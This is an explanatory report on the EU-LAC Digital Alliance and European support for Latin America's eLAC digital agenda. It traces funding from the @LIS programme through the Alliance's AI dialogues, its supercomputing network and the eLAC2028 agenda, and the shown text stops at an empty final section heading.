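# The EU-LAC Digital Alliance and European support for the eLAC digital agenda and regional AI policy

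## From the @LIS programme to the Digital Alliance

The EU-LAC Digital Alliance is a voluntary framework in which the European Union and 24 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean (LAC) hold regular talks on digital policy and run joint projects in connectivity, satellite data, business and artificial intelligence. It began in Bogotá on 14 March 2023. European funding for digital cooperation with the region dates back to @LIS (Alliance for the Information Society), a programme the European Commission designed in 2001. @LIS helped to fund a research network and a regional policy process that are now part of the Alliance.

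The policy process is eLAC, a digital agenda that LAC governments renew every few years. ECLAC, the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL in Spanish), coordinates it from Santiago. Governments discuss each edition at a preparatory meeting and adopt it at a ministerial conference. For eLAC2026, they met in Montevideo in March 2024 and approved the text in Santiago that November, according to the timeline in *The EU-LAC Digital Alliance Journey* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. As technical secretariat, ECLAC supplies studies and statistics, helps organise the meetings and works with a "focal point" in each national government on indicators of progress. Torreblanca, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting regions, closing gaps, building sovereignty*, describe LAC as the only region in the world with a stable process of this kind. They call its cycle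 biennial, though eLAC2015, which ministers approved in Lima in 2010, ran for five years.

The EU works with the region on the substance of digital policy through ECLAC, but its counterpart at summits is the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), a political forum of the region's 33 countries.

### @LIS and its evaluation

The Commission approved @LIS with a budget of €85 million and planned to launch it at a conference in Seville in April 2002 (CORDIS, *Commission approves collaborative information society programme with Latin America*). The Commission was to pay up to €63.5 million, and the European and Latin American participants the remaining €21.5 million. According to the programme's final evaluation, *@lis Programme* (Avila, Canessa and colleagues, 2008), the Commission ultimately paid about €60 million, which is consistent with the evaluation's finding that the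 programme used 95% of the money assigned to it.

The money went into 24 contracts. Five covered what the programme called horizontal actions: a political dialogue under ECLAC, a network of telecommunications regulators under their regional forum Regulatel, a dialogue on technical standards with the European standards body ETSI, a research network under the ALICE project, and an office to link all the participants. The other 19 were demonstration projects in local government, education, health and social inclusion. CORDIS's *Call for proposals for information society demonstration projects* required each consortium to have at least eight partners from at least three EU member states and one Latin American country, with a European non-profit body as the applicant.

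Avila and colleagues gave the whole programme 3.5 out of 5. They rated eight demonstration projects very positively and six positively, and found faults in the other five. The health projects did best because other places copied them and they worked together to influence health policy. Projects on inclusion and electronic government did worst, with a few exceptions. Some consortia had spent heavily on software and content, much of it from the European partners, that was never finished, never installed or not used as planned. The better projects had fewer members, split the budget more evenly between the two regions, and involved their Latin American partners in the design. Some of these problems probably began with the call for proposals, which reserved the lead for European bodies.

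The score calls for some caution. The four evaluators interviewed 88 people, all programme participants, and received 67 online replies, 24 of them also from participants. They also noted that internet and mobile use in Latin America was growing fast anyway, mostly because of the market, so they could not measure how much @LIS had added.

In their view, the two contributions that stood out were RedCLARA and eLAC, rather than any of the demonstration projects. RedCLARA, which ALICE helped to create, is a network that links Latin American universities and research centres with one another and with the European research network. Before it existed, only five countries in the region had access to Internet2, the North American equivalent, and the others faced a price of around $300,000 a year. In the case of eLAC, ECLAC's dialogue had brought digital policy to the highest levels of government and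 prompted countries to write their own digital agendas.

RedCLARA's link to Europe depended on the European subsidy, and universities were using the network well below its capacity. The eLAC dialogue had attracted few participants from outside government. Avila and colleagues criticised coordination most harshly, saying that the demonstration projects had little to do with one another or with the eLAC agenda. This may be partly because eLAC started in 2005, three years after @LIS.

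### @LIS2 and the decade of the cable

For @LIS2, the Commission kept the parts of @LIS that had worked. The new programme, which opened at ECLAC's headquarters on 17 March 2009, consisted of three contracts with regional bodies and had no demonstration projects. The EU provided €22 million, and the partners' contributions brought the total to about €31 million (López Pourailly, 2009, *At ECLAC, Three projects launched under the @LIS2 Programme*).

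- ECLAC received €9 million and added €3 million for the policy dialogue, including the carrying out and evaluation of the eLAC plan. It was the largest cooperation project the commission had ever undertaken.
- RedCLARA received €12 million, and the countries of the region added €6 million, for ALICE2, which was to give the research network its own fibre and build research communities around it.
- Regulatel received €1 million and its members added €252,800 for exchanges between telecommunications regulators.

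The launch announcement gave the period as 2009 to 2012, while RedCLARA's *@LIS2 Programme* has it running to 2013.

ECLAC's *Implementation of the Action Lines of WSIS in Latin America* (2011), a submission to the United Nations, documents fairly well what ECLAC did with its share up to the end of 2011. ECLAC supported eLAC2015 and set up a commission to choose its indicators. In 2010 it also started a Regional Dialogue on Broadband with the Chilean government. Six countries attended the first meeting and nine attended the second, where they questioned the large telecommunications operators directly about the price of international connections. In 2011 ECLAC opened an observatory that published tariffs and speeds by country, and the governments agreed on a common definition of broadband, with a modest minimum download speed of 256 kilobits per second. Telecommunications ministers of the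 South American union UNASUR then endorsed what the dialogue had agreed on interconnection.

These results are shared statistics and definitions and a habit of meeting, which are distinct from economic effects. ECLAC estimated that a 10% rise in broadband penetration would add 0.16% to growth in Latin America, compared with as much as 2.5% in studies of richer countries. It also reported that 70% of the region's microenterprises had no internet access. Ministers were due to review eLAC2015 in March 2013 and met that April, as @LIS2 was ending.

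There was no third phase, and for the next ten years the most visible cooperation was BELLA (Building the Europe Link to Latin America). It continued the research-network work of ALICE and ALICE2 with a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic between Portugal and Brazil. The cable came into service in 2021, and a land backbone extends the connection to Argentina, Chile, Ecuador and Panama. An EEAS factsheet, *EU-Latin America and the Caribbean Digital Alliance* (2026), credits BELLA with 35,000 km of submarine cable and 65 million people connected. The length must include the land networks, because Portugal and Brazil are only some 6,000 km apart by sea. The 65 million are presumably the people who study and work at the connected institutions, since BELLA serves research and education networks rather than households.

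By 2023 there were other projects alongside the cable, including a regional cyber competence centre (LAC4) in the Dominican Republic and EL PAcCTO, a programme against organised crime whose work included cybercrime. There had been no common framework for all this work since @LIS2.

### The Digital Alliance as an institution

EU and CELAC foreign ministers called for such a framework in October 2022. Five months later Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, launched the Alliance in Bogotá with the Colombian government and representatives of other states from both regions. The Alliance falls under the EU's strategy for investment abroad, which gave the press release, European Commission's *Global Gateway* (2023), its title. The Alliance had a coordinating platform for each region. ECLAC was the platform for the LAC countries, and the Digital for Development (D4D)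 Hub was the platform for "Team Europe" (the EU institutions, member states, development agencies and public banks). The Commission's development department had set up the Hub to plan digital projects with member states.

The Alliance's founding text, a Joint Declaration, followed on 17 July 2023 at the EU-CELAC summit in Brussels. The declaration, which Brazil's foreign ministry published in full, describes the Alliance as "an informal, values-based framework for cooperation", open to every LAC country and EU member state. The signatories promised to meet regularly, review progress every year and hold a dialogue aimed at "reinforcing and converging" their digital rules, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and AI. They named two reference texts, the EU's declaration on digital rights and the regional digital agenda, eLAC2024. The Alliance is not a treaty, and the declaration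 contains no budget, no voting rules, no duty to change any law and no procedure for leaving.

Detail came in Cartagena, Colombia, on 27–29 November 2023, when more than 150 officials and representatives of companies, universities and civil society met, by the count in BMZ Digital.Global's *Recap*, from the German development ministry's digital platform. They agreed a short set of conclusions, which together with the Joint Declaration now serve as the Alliance's guiding framework, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance*. The conclusions, in D4D Hub's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance Days* (2024), divide the work into five themes and a separate strand for the Caribbean, and give each theme to a few LAC governments that lead it jointly with European partners:

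- Cybersecurity went to Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Trinidad and Tobago, with the French agency Expertise France.
- Brazil and Chile took AI, with Spain and Slovenia. Uruguay and Germany have since joined them.
- Uruguay took data governance, with Spain's public-administration foundation FIIAPP.
- Costa Rica and Guatemala took e-governance, with Estonia's e-Governance Academy.
- Ecuador and Mexico took connectivity, with the German agency GIZ.

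Co-leadership gives LAC governments a say over subjects and venues that they lacked in the @LIS consortia, but the two sides still have unequal resources. European agencies bring staff and budgets to each theme, and the Alliance's secretariat can be reached at a GIZ address. The conclusions also contained few commitments. Each theme received an objective for 2025, such as an "improved free and safe flow of data" between the regions, but no indicator to measure progress. The next step for four of the five themes was "follow-up dialogue and training". The next cybersecurity meeting was set for February 2024. The Caribbean strand had meetings due in January 2024 and a June 2024 deadline for a toolbox of legal and regulatory help.

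The EEAS's *Europe and Latin America & the Caribbean together in the Digital race* (2025) reports nine dialogues. The 2024 meetings on AI and connectivity took place at the same venues and in the same weeks as the eLAC preparatory meeting in Montevideo and the ministerial conference in Santiago. Ministers' staff could therefore attend the dialogue and the eLAC meeting on one trip, and European agencies were present while governments settled their regional agenda.

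Leaders addressed the Alliance again at the CELAC-EU summit in Santa Marta, Colombia, on 9 November 2025. The Commission counts the summit's declaration as a reaffirmation of the Alliance, but the wording is more reserved. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint declaration of the 4th CELAC-EU Summit* (2025), leaders "recognise the progress made" by the Alliance and mention two projects, a supercomputing network and satellite connections for remote places. Just before that, in the paragraph on AI and human rights online, they uphold each state's sovereign right to decide its own technology policies. Venezuela and Nicaragua, which do not belong to the Alliance, declined to sign the declaration, according to Aranguren Hernández's *EU-Latin America summit confronts trade tensions and regional divisions* (2025).

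In May 2025, Torreblanca and colleagues counted four pillars in the Alliance's work. By 2026 there was a fifth, which includes the supercomputing network. The European Commission's 2026 page on the Alliance lists a dozen implementing partners, most of which correspond to one project each.

| Pillar | Main project | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital policy and governance | Policy dialogues | GIZ, FIIAPP, Expertise France, e-Governance Academy, ECLAC, LAC4 and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia |
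| Secure, high-speed connectivity | BELLA II, the extension of the land network | RedCLARA |
| Digital economy and public–private collaboration | Digital Accelerator, which pairs start-ups with larger companies | Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre |
| Earth observation and space | Two data centres for Copernicus, the EU's satellite programme | European Space Agency (Panama), University of Chile (Chile) |
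| Digital transformation and technological advancement | Supercomputing network | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body |

The list includes ECLAC and RedCLARA, the two bodies behind the best-rated results of @LIS, but not Regulatel. The countable targets include at least 20 policy dialogues, 50 joint ventures through the Accelerator (the 2023 declaration had aimed for at least 40) and an extension of BELLA to Peru, Costa Rica, Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras.

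### Who belongs

Twenty LAC countries endorsed the Joint Declaration in July 2023, and the European Commission named them all at the time. Later counts differ, mostly because more countries joined and some texts apply the newer total to the original signing. Belize joined in February 2024, which probably explains why EEAS's *Operational Takeaways High-Level Policy Dialogue on Cybersecurity* (2024), from the same month, reports that 21 LAC governments signed the 2023 declaration. The Commission's 2026 page gives the number of countries that adopted it in Brussels as 24.

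The EEAS timeline dates Guyana's entry to July 2024, but an EU press release announcing it, Delegation of the European Union to Russia's *Guyana Formally Joins The EU LAC Digital Alliance* (2024), came out on 24 September. Grenada followed in December 2024. Bolivia was next, and its case shows how a country joins this informal framework. In early February 2025 the EU side took an amendment of the declaration through the Council's working party on Latin America, as documented in the record under the Austrian Parliament's *Joint Declaration on a Digital Alliance European Union* (2025). Bolivia's digital agency was still presenting the step as news more than a year later, in AGETIC's *Boletín De Prensa* (2026) of 25 May. The headline says Bolivia is joining, but the text says it is "consolidating" its participation, so February 2025 is the better date for its membership.

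That makes 24 of the region's 33 countries. Outside are Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela and five small island states of the eastern Caribbean.

### The money

At the Bogotá launch the Commission announced €145 million from Team Europe, including €50 million from the EU budget. By the July summit the total had risen to €172 million. The Commission's 2026 page lists €214 million, with €94 million from the EU budget and €120 million from eight member states (Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain). Sweden, a contributor in 2023, is no longer listed, and Portugal has been added. Most of the growth since Bogotá has come from the EU budget, whose share rose from about a third to 44%.

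The €94 million from the EU budget is a modest increase on the first @LIS. It is about 50% more than that programme's ceiling more than twenty years earlier, before adjusting for inflation, and it has to cover more countries and a much wider range of work. The Alliance is also small compared with Global Gateway, which Torreblanca and colleagues put at €45 billion for the region up to 2027. That would make the Alliance's whole budget about 0.5% of Global Gateway's. They support the Alliance and want it strengthened, but they say Global Gateway is underfunded and has attracted little private investment.

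All the Alliance's totals, including the overall €214 million, are budgets. Neither the Commission's page nor the EEAS factsheet gives the amount contracted or paid out, so neither shows how much has reached projects in the region. They also don't make clear how much of the €120 million from member states is new money rather than funding for existing agency programmes. Evaluators of @LIS, by contrast, could compare spending with the budget once the programme had closed.

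## The case for partnership with Europe: the AI dialogues and projects

EU officials and the governments in the Digital Alliance defend it by arguing that both regions want technology to serve people and respect their rights, and that both rely too heavily on suppliers in the United States and China. They conclude that the two regions should bring their rules closer together and invest jointly.

The EU calls the shared outlook "human-centric". In *Digital is the path to growth in Latin America & the Caribbean* (2024), the EEAS argues that common principles on human rights make it easier for AI rules to converge. It adds that the two regions together have about a third of the UN's members, enough to influence global rules. But "human-centric" is a very general principle, and governments that agree AI should benefit people can still disagree about what a law should forbid.

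Torreblanca and colleagues make the fullest argument about dependence. They cite an ECLAC estimate that 75% to 85% of the data circulating in South America passes through Miami. The region has 41 cloud providers, compared with 308 in Europe, and less than 2% of AI training material is in Spanish. Spain's foreign ministry, which has an interest in the Alliance, funded their paper. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, similarly argues in its *Call for LAC Researchers for Joint Use Cases* that countries without enough computing power risk depending on technology from elsewhere.

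Latin American participants also talk about sovereignty, but they often mean their own country's. When officials from Brazil and Chile discussed their AI bills at an Alliance meeting in 2025, they presented regulation as a way of exercising national technological sovereignty. That is slightly at odds with the aim of convergence.

The argument about dependence also has a weak point, because Europe is dependent too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market in both regions, as Torreblanca and colleagues acknowledge, so Europe is in no position to replace them in Latin America. Europe has more to offer where it owns the equipment, such as research cables, Earth observation satellites and public supercomputers, and most of the Alliance's larger projects are in these fields.

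### The AI dialogues

The Alliance works on AI mainly through policy dialogues, which bring together officials, companies, researchers and civil society. The German development ministry and the European Commission jointly fund them. After a dialogue, the organisers may draw up "operational takeaways", a non-binding list of activities that the two regions could carry out together. Four dialogues between March 2024 and September 2025 dealt with AI.

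In March 2024, the EU and ECLAC organised a dialogue on AI in Montevideo during the eLAC preparatory meeting, as the D4D Hub announced in *EU-LAC Digital Alliance Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Participants discussed AI governance and common standards, training for public administrations, and uses of AI for sustainable development. The main outcome was a study trip in October 2024, when civil servants from Brazil, Chile and Uruguay visited Spain's AI supervision agency and Slovenia's Vega supercomputer.

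The EU and Chile chaired the next dialogue at ECLAC's headquarters in Santiago on 5 and 6 November 2024, and the eLAC ministerial conference followed on 7 and 8 November, according to ECLAC's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance High-Level Policy Dialogues* (2024). The agenda was more technical, covering supercomputers, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under adapted rules. The meeting produced the list of activities that provides the best basis for judging the Alliance's AI work.

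The EU and the Brazilian government hosted the July 2025 dialogue in São Paulo, with help from ECLAC, GIZ, the Brazilian internet body NIC.br and the Slovenian centre IRCAI, which works under the auspices of UNESCO. IRCAI had taken over the AI component of the Alliance that May (IRCAI, 2025). Its job is to run dialogues and training and to help countries with AI strategies. The delegates discussed supercomputing, language models, data protection and the governance of online platforms. Brazil and Slovenia endorsed the Hamburg Declaration, a statement on using AI responsibly for the UN's development goals. The EEAS counted about 115 participants from 21 LAC countries and 12 EU member states, but nine of the 12 EU states were represented only by their embassies or consulates.

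In September 2025, the Commission organised a week of meetings in La Antigua, Guatemala, with ECLAC, the D4D Hub, the European Space Agency and Spain's development agency. More than 200 people attended, and AI was one of several subjects. At the AI dialogue on 24 September, participants reviewed progress before the Santa Marta summit, and the Alliance and ECLAC presented the Latin American AI Index (ILIA), which ranks countries by their level of AI development. The EEAS account of the week mentions no new list of AI activities.

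There may have been no high-level AI dialogue in 2026. The European Commission lists no dialogue of any kind after La Antigua, and IRCAI announced plans in November 2025 for one in Slovenia in 2027. The Commission's list doesn't show whether the eLAC conference of December 2026 includes an Alliance session.

### ECLAC's two roles

The official reason for pairing the first two dialogues with eLAC meetings was to connect the Alliance's work with the agenda of the whole region. Governments told the EU in Santiago that they valued the arrangement. It also suited ECLAC, which works on both programmes. ECLAC can stop them from duplicating each other and share useful results with the LAC countries outside the Alliance.

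However, ECLAC also has a stake in what the Alliance supports. The Santiago list includes help for ECLAC's digital observatory, its AI training for public servants and the AI index. One eLAC2026 target is for six countries to reach the index's top group, the "pioneers", which in 2024 included only Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The EU has therefore offered to support a measure that LAC governments use to judge their own agenda. The governments still decide what goes into eLAC, but this support gives the EU some influence over how they track their progress.

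### What countries signed up for in Santiago

The EEAS's *Operational takeaways on AI* (2024) combines proposals from Cartagena, Montevideo and Santiago. Seven civil society organisations, including Access Now and Derechos Digitales, also contributed. It lists 17 activities and the countries interested in each. Any Alliance member can take part, and signing up creates no obligation. The table shows the 12 activities most relevant here.

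| Activity | LAC governments interested |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogues on AI policy | Belize, Brazil, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Guatemala, Jamaica, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
| Help with drafting national AI rules | Brazil, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
| Workshops for civil servants, including on the EU's AI Act | Belize, Brazil, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Grenada, Guatemala, Jamaica, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
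| Wider coverage of the region by the OECD's AI observatory | Belize, Brazil, Costa Rica, Grenada, Uruguay |
| AI indicators for ECLAC's digital observatory | Belize, Brazil, Grenada, Uruguay |
| Support for the Latin American AI Index | Brazil, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Paraguay, Suriname, Uruguay |
| Supercomputing network: dialogues on investment and on linking machines | Argentina, Belize, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Paraguay, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
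| Supercomputing network: training and exchanges of researchers | Argentina, Belize, Brazil, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Grenada, Guatemala, Jamaica, Paraguay, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
| Supercomputing network: joint research projects | Argentina, Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Language models in languages other than English | Belize, Brazil, Dominican Republic, Uruguay |
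| Training on regulatory sandboxes | Dominican Republic, Grenada, Jamaica, Paraguay, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
| A regulatory sandbox for Central America | Belize, Guatemala, Jamaica, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |

The other five activities are cooperation among LAC countries with European support, AI literacy for citizens, exchanges between AI observatories, workshops on building shared supercomputers, and study visits to computing centres.

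The legal activities show most clearly what the EU hoped to gain. The workshops were to give officials an "in-depth understanding" of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and of laws already adopted or well advanced in LAC countries. They were also to cover how to set up authorities to enforce such laws. The stated purpose was to promote "regulatory standards and convergence".

Small states showed the most interest. Grenada, which was only then joining the Alliance, signed up for 15 of the 17 activities and Jamaica for 14. This may be because they have few specialists of their own, although signing up was also easy. Argentina's government was interested only in computing. Chile hosted the meeting and helps lead the Alliance's AI work, but the only Chilean body to sign up was a university supercomputing laboratory, which chose two of the observatory and index activities. The governments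 of Colombia and Mexico did not sign up for anything. Spain and Slovenia, which already helped lead the AI work, were the only EU member states to sign up.

### The supercomputing network

High-performance computing (HPC) uses very large, fast computers for work such as climate simulation and AI training. Latin America has some of these machines, but they are unevenly spread, and private companies run several of the largest. The HPC network on the Santiago list was meant to help researchers share these machines and work with European centres. Possible joint projects included language models, climate modelling and drug discovery.

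The idea took 21 months to become a project. At the São Paulo dialogue in July 2025, the EU gave an initial budget of €3 million. On 10 October, the directors of European and Latin American computing centres signed a declaration of intent at an EU investment forum in Brussels. Work began in August 2026, and the partners presented the network at a conference in Córdoba, Argentina, on 22 September. According to EuroHPC JU's *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI* (2026), the project will last two years and start with seven countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads a consortium of seven European institutions. The other six are in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Slovenia.

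Official figures for the budget conflict. An undated EEAS factsheet, *High Performance Computing*, lists up to €6 million from the EU, up to €1 million from Spain and about €8 million from Brazil. The EEAS used the same figures in January 2026 in *Alianza Digital UE-América Latina y el Caribe*. But in November 2026, after work had begun, the news agency EFE put the EU's contribution at €3 million, in ABC Color's *UE y Latinoamérica conectan sus recursos de supercomputación para impulsar la IA*. The lower figure fits a statement by the EU commissioner Jozef Síkela, who said in October 2025 that the partners were together investing "over €12 million", according to *NLHPC Strengthens Regional Leadership Following Agreement Signed at the Global Gateway Forum* (2025), from the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling. Subtracting €8 million from Brazil and €1 million from Spain leaves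 about €3 million for the EU. The EU's contribution to the present project is therefore more likely to be €3 million, and €6 million was probably a ceiling, but confirming this would require the grant agreement.

If the EU's share is €3 million, it comes to about €214,000 per Latin American country per year, and some of that presumably pays for the European institutions' work. This would be enough for courses, some research staff and technical support, but not for a supercomputer. Still, €3 million would be more than the EU envisaged in a 2020 call for the same kind of cooperation, CORDIS's *International Cooperation on HPC*, which proposed a grant of up to €500,000.

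Brazil's planned spending is larger than the EU's on either figure. EuroHPC JU describes the Brazilian and Spanish programmes as aligned with the network, which suggests that the €8 million is national spending alongside the project rather than a payment into a common fund.

Ten LAC governments were interested in linking supercomputers, but only Argentina, Costa Rica and Uruguay are among the first seven countries in the network. The other four are Brazil, which had signed up for training and study visits, and Chile, Colombia and Mexico, whose governments had not signed up for any of the computing activities. Some universities and laboratories in those last three countries, however, belong to SCALAC, a Latin American association of computing centres that supported the idea. According to the EEAS factsheet, cooperation will begin with the most advanced centres and then expand. This makes technical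 sense, but it means the Caribbean states will have to wait to join.

Some of them may join sooner through an open call that EuroHPC JU published on 23 November 2026. It invites organisations across LAC to apply by 25 January 2027 to join the network's research projects as "collaborating sites". The selected sites will start work in 2027 at the earliest, so they will have at most about a year and a half before the project ends. The project also aims to give Latin American researchers more access to Europe's supercomputers, according to *Supercomputing connects Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), an article by the Portuguese partner, INESC TEC. That access would be useful, but the researchers would be relying on machines in another region.

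### The rest of the Santiago list

Progress on the other activities has been uneven. The AI dialogues continued in São Paulo and La Antigua, and the launch of the AI index in La Antigua gave it the publicity planned in the list. The EEAS counts a visit by Latin American AI experts to supercomputers in Spain and Slovenia among the Alliance's achievements. This seems to be the October 2024 trip, which preceded the Santiago meeting and so can't be a result of it.

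Language models have received attention but little identifiable funding. Delegates in São Paulo visited an AI centre at the city's university to learn about Latam-GPT, a model that Chile started and other countries in the region are helping to build. The supercomputing network will also work on language models in Spanish and Portuguese, according to ABC Color. The closest match to a sandbox is a project in which eight Central American countries are updating their rules to attract investment and make it easier to adopt AI. The EEAS lists it among the Alliance's regional initiatives but doesn't describe it as a sandbox.

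The legal activities have the fewest visible results. EU staff have met members of Brazil's Congress and their advisers to discuss AI regulation, but these talks had already begun by the time of the Santiago meeting. An adviser from the European AI Office gave a speech on the AI Act in São Paulo, which is much less than the practical workshops on the list. IRCAI says it supports countries developing AI strategies and ethical guidelines, but its two 2025 articles on the Alliance don't name any country it has helped to draft a law.

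One can fairly object that the AI work is voluntary, small and mostly made up of meetings, and some of the Alliance's own officials share this concern. BMZ Digital.Global (2024) reported that Félix Fernández-Shaw, the Commission's director for Latin America and the Caribbean, closed the Santiago dialogues by calling it "crucial" to turn the talks into concrete projects.

The Alliance's supporters can reply that the meetings build on networks that already work. The EU had funded joint computing projects with Latin America for about twenty years before the Santiago dialogue. BELLA II, the extension of the research network, offers researchers a trial supercomputing service at SCALAC centres in nine countries. In one of its first uses, a team at the Universidad del Valle de Guatemala simulated how nanoparticles from shrimp-processing waste could remove pollutants from water. Such studies usually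 take months, but these machines can shorten them to weeks, according to the BELLA Programme's *From simulation to solution*.

This is a good reply for computing, where the cable, laboratories and working relationships were in place. But the funding is short-term. BELLA II's EU grant, agreed in December 2022, lasts 48 months, so the project may need new money just as the supercomputing network gets going. The reply is much weaker for AI law, where the Alliance has so far produced mainly discussion.

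### Targets and results

Official pages on the Alliance mix targets with results. The Alliance aims to hold 20 policy dialogues, a target that measures only whether the meetings take place. The Commission's page lists 12 events up to September 2025, including an introductory event in San Salvador and the Cartagena meeting, while the EEAS counts nine. By either count, the Alliance was roughly halfway to its target.

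The Digital Accelerator's target of 50 joint ventures is more substantial. A large company publishes a problem it wants to solve, and a start-up proposes a digital solution. Selected pairs of companies from the two regions receive money and advice to bring the product to market. By September 2025 the Accelerator had supported nearly 90 partnerships, and its members had published close to 400 problems. Its network had grown to more than 300 corporations and 1,500 smaller firms.

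That looks like the Alliance's clearest success against a target, if the EEAS's "innovation partnerships" are the same as the Commission's "joint ventures". In this programme a joint venture seems to mean a company and a start-up working together on a problem, rather than a new business they both own. The EEAS doesn't report how many of the partnerships led to sales, or how many involved AI. The Commission also wants 100 EU organisations to take part and 40 of them to collaborate for the first time, but its page gives no results for either target.

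## The case for a regional agenda with many partners

ECLAC and many LAC governments share the EU's worry about dependence on foreign technology but draw a different conclusion. They want the region to set its own priorities, concentrate on the parts of the AI industry where it has an advantage, and buy from several suppliers so that it does not depend on any one of them. They welcome Europe as one partner among others.

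Latin American and Caribbean governments began working on a regional digital agenda before Europe supported it. In July 2000, at a meeting convened by Brazil and ECLAC, they approved the Florianópolis Declaration on using information technology for development, according to ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*. The European Commission designed @LIS the following year. By 2003 the governments had also taken up internet governance and open-source software, both of which affect who controls technology. European money later helped turn the governments' meetings into a regular process.

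At the Santiago conference in November 2024, Chile's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, named dependence on foreign technologies as one of the region's main digital challenges. He wanted LAC countries to innovate more themselves and to play a substantive part in global digital governance, according to ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025).

### What eLAC2026 contains on AI

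The governments at that conference adopted eLAC2026, which has 38 objectives. Six of them form a chapter on innovation, emerging technologies and AI, and others deal with the infrastructure and skills that AI needs. The table draws on ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024).

| Subject | What governments agreed to do | Related target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
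| Computing and data centres | Invest in data centres and in more processing power for AI | None |
| AI rules | Write guidelines and regulations that protect rights, reduce bias and stay flexible as the technology changes | None |
| Uses of AI | Apply AI in health, education, climate policy and key industries, with an emphasis on local solutions | None |
| Skills | Fund AI research, education and training | 50% of people with basic digital skills (from 45%) and 20% with advanced ones (from 14%) |
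| Open technology | Share software, AI models and data based on open standards | None |
| Overall level of AI development | Take part in global, regional and national AI initiatives | Six "pioneers" in the Latin American AI Index (from three) |

The agenda mentions "digital sovereignty" once, in an objective on building networks of companies, universities and technology parks. Governments commit to strengthening it by developing their countries' computing capacity. They don't define the term or set a target for computing, so nobody can tell from the agenda's indicators whether the region has become less dependent. The infrastructure targets measure 5G coverage, household broadband and connection speeds.

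eLAC2026 also includes regulatory convergence, but in a different sense from the Digital Alliance. The governments want to bring their own rules closer together to make digital trade within the region easier, and this objective does not concern European law. The text mentions neither the EU nor the Alliance, although the Alliance's founding declaration cited eLAC2024. The outside commitments it cites are mainly those of the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

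Governments have kept Europe out of the agenda's text, but ECLAC works with European partners on some of the agenda's instruments. *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC* (Llinás Vargas, 2026), written by the director of the ECLAC division in charge of the agenda, lists the Alliance's high-level dialogues as part of eLAC's policy dialogue, alongside the ministerial conference and the working groups. At the 2024 conference, an ECLAC official introduced eLAC's policy laboratory together with the head of ECLAC's strategic alliance with the German development ministry.

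Some of the region's own tools also borrow from Europe. Ripani's *Marco regional de competencias digitales para América Latina y el Caribe* sets out a common description of the digital skills people need, the first designed for the region. It takes its structure and list of skills from the EU's framework for citizens, but the team designed it with people in the region to fit local needs. The region used European work because it was useful and adapted it for its own purposes, which is a fairly good example of what supporters of a regional agenda want.

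The AI working group has also produced a practical guide for public bodies considering an AI project. It has three phases and ten steps, with points at which officials decide whether to continue. They have to define the problem and the public benefit they expect, then compare AI with solutions that don't use it. That comparison could save a small administration from buying a system it doesn't need. ECLAC's digital observatory covers all 33 countries of the region, including the nine outside the Alliance, and has 15 indicators on AI.

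### What changed in eLAC2028

On 2 December 2026, ministers and officials meeting in São Paulo adopted the next edition, eLAC2028, now called the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reports that 24 countries approved it and that Brazil took over the chair from Chile. The Digital Alliance also has 24 LAC members, but they may not be the same countries. Cuba, for instance, attended the 2024 eLAC conference but is not in the Alliance.

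The new agenda, eLAC2028, has 36 objectives, two fewer than eLAC2026. *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report published by 24 Horas, reports that they aim to build the capacity and conditions needed for AI infrastructure and to deal with the economic and social changes that AI brings. Digital sovereignty, which appeared as a phrase near the middle of the old text, is now a regional priority, according to the headline of TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026).

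The conference programme reflected the same shift. The first of the eight working sessions listed was about digital sovereignty, and the second covered connectivity, computing and data. Three had AI in their titles: one on productive transformation, one on democracy and one on governance. Another dealt with skills and changes in work.

ECLAC explained its reasoning in a position paper whose title translates as "From connecting to transforming: capturing value in the age of artificial intelligence". According to Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026), ECLAC argues that more internet access and more digital processes are no longer enough. Countries also need to develop and keep technological capacity, or most of the economic value will go elsewhere. ECLAC thinks this is happening too slowly. It warns in Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina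 perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (2026), published three days after the conference, that the region is missing its chance to use AI to escape from low productivity.

This aim is more demanding than that of eLAC2026 and harder to check. A government can count households with broadband, but it would need detailed information about companies to work out how much of the value created by an AI system stays in the country.

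### Several suppliers and one voice

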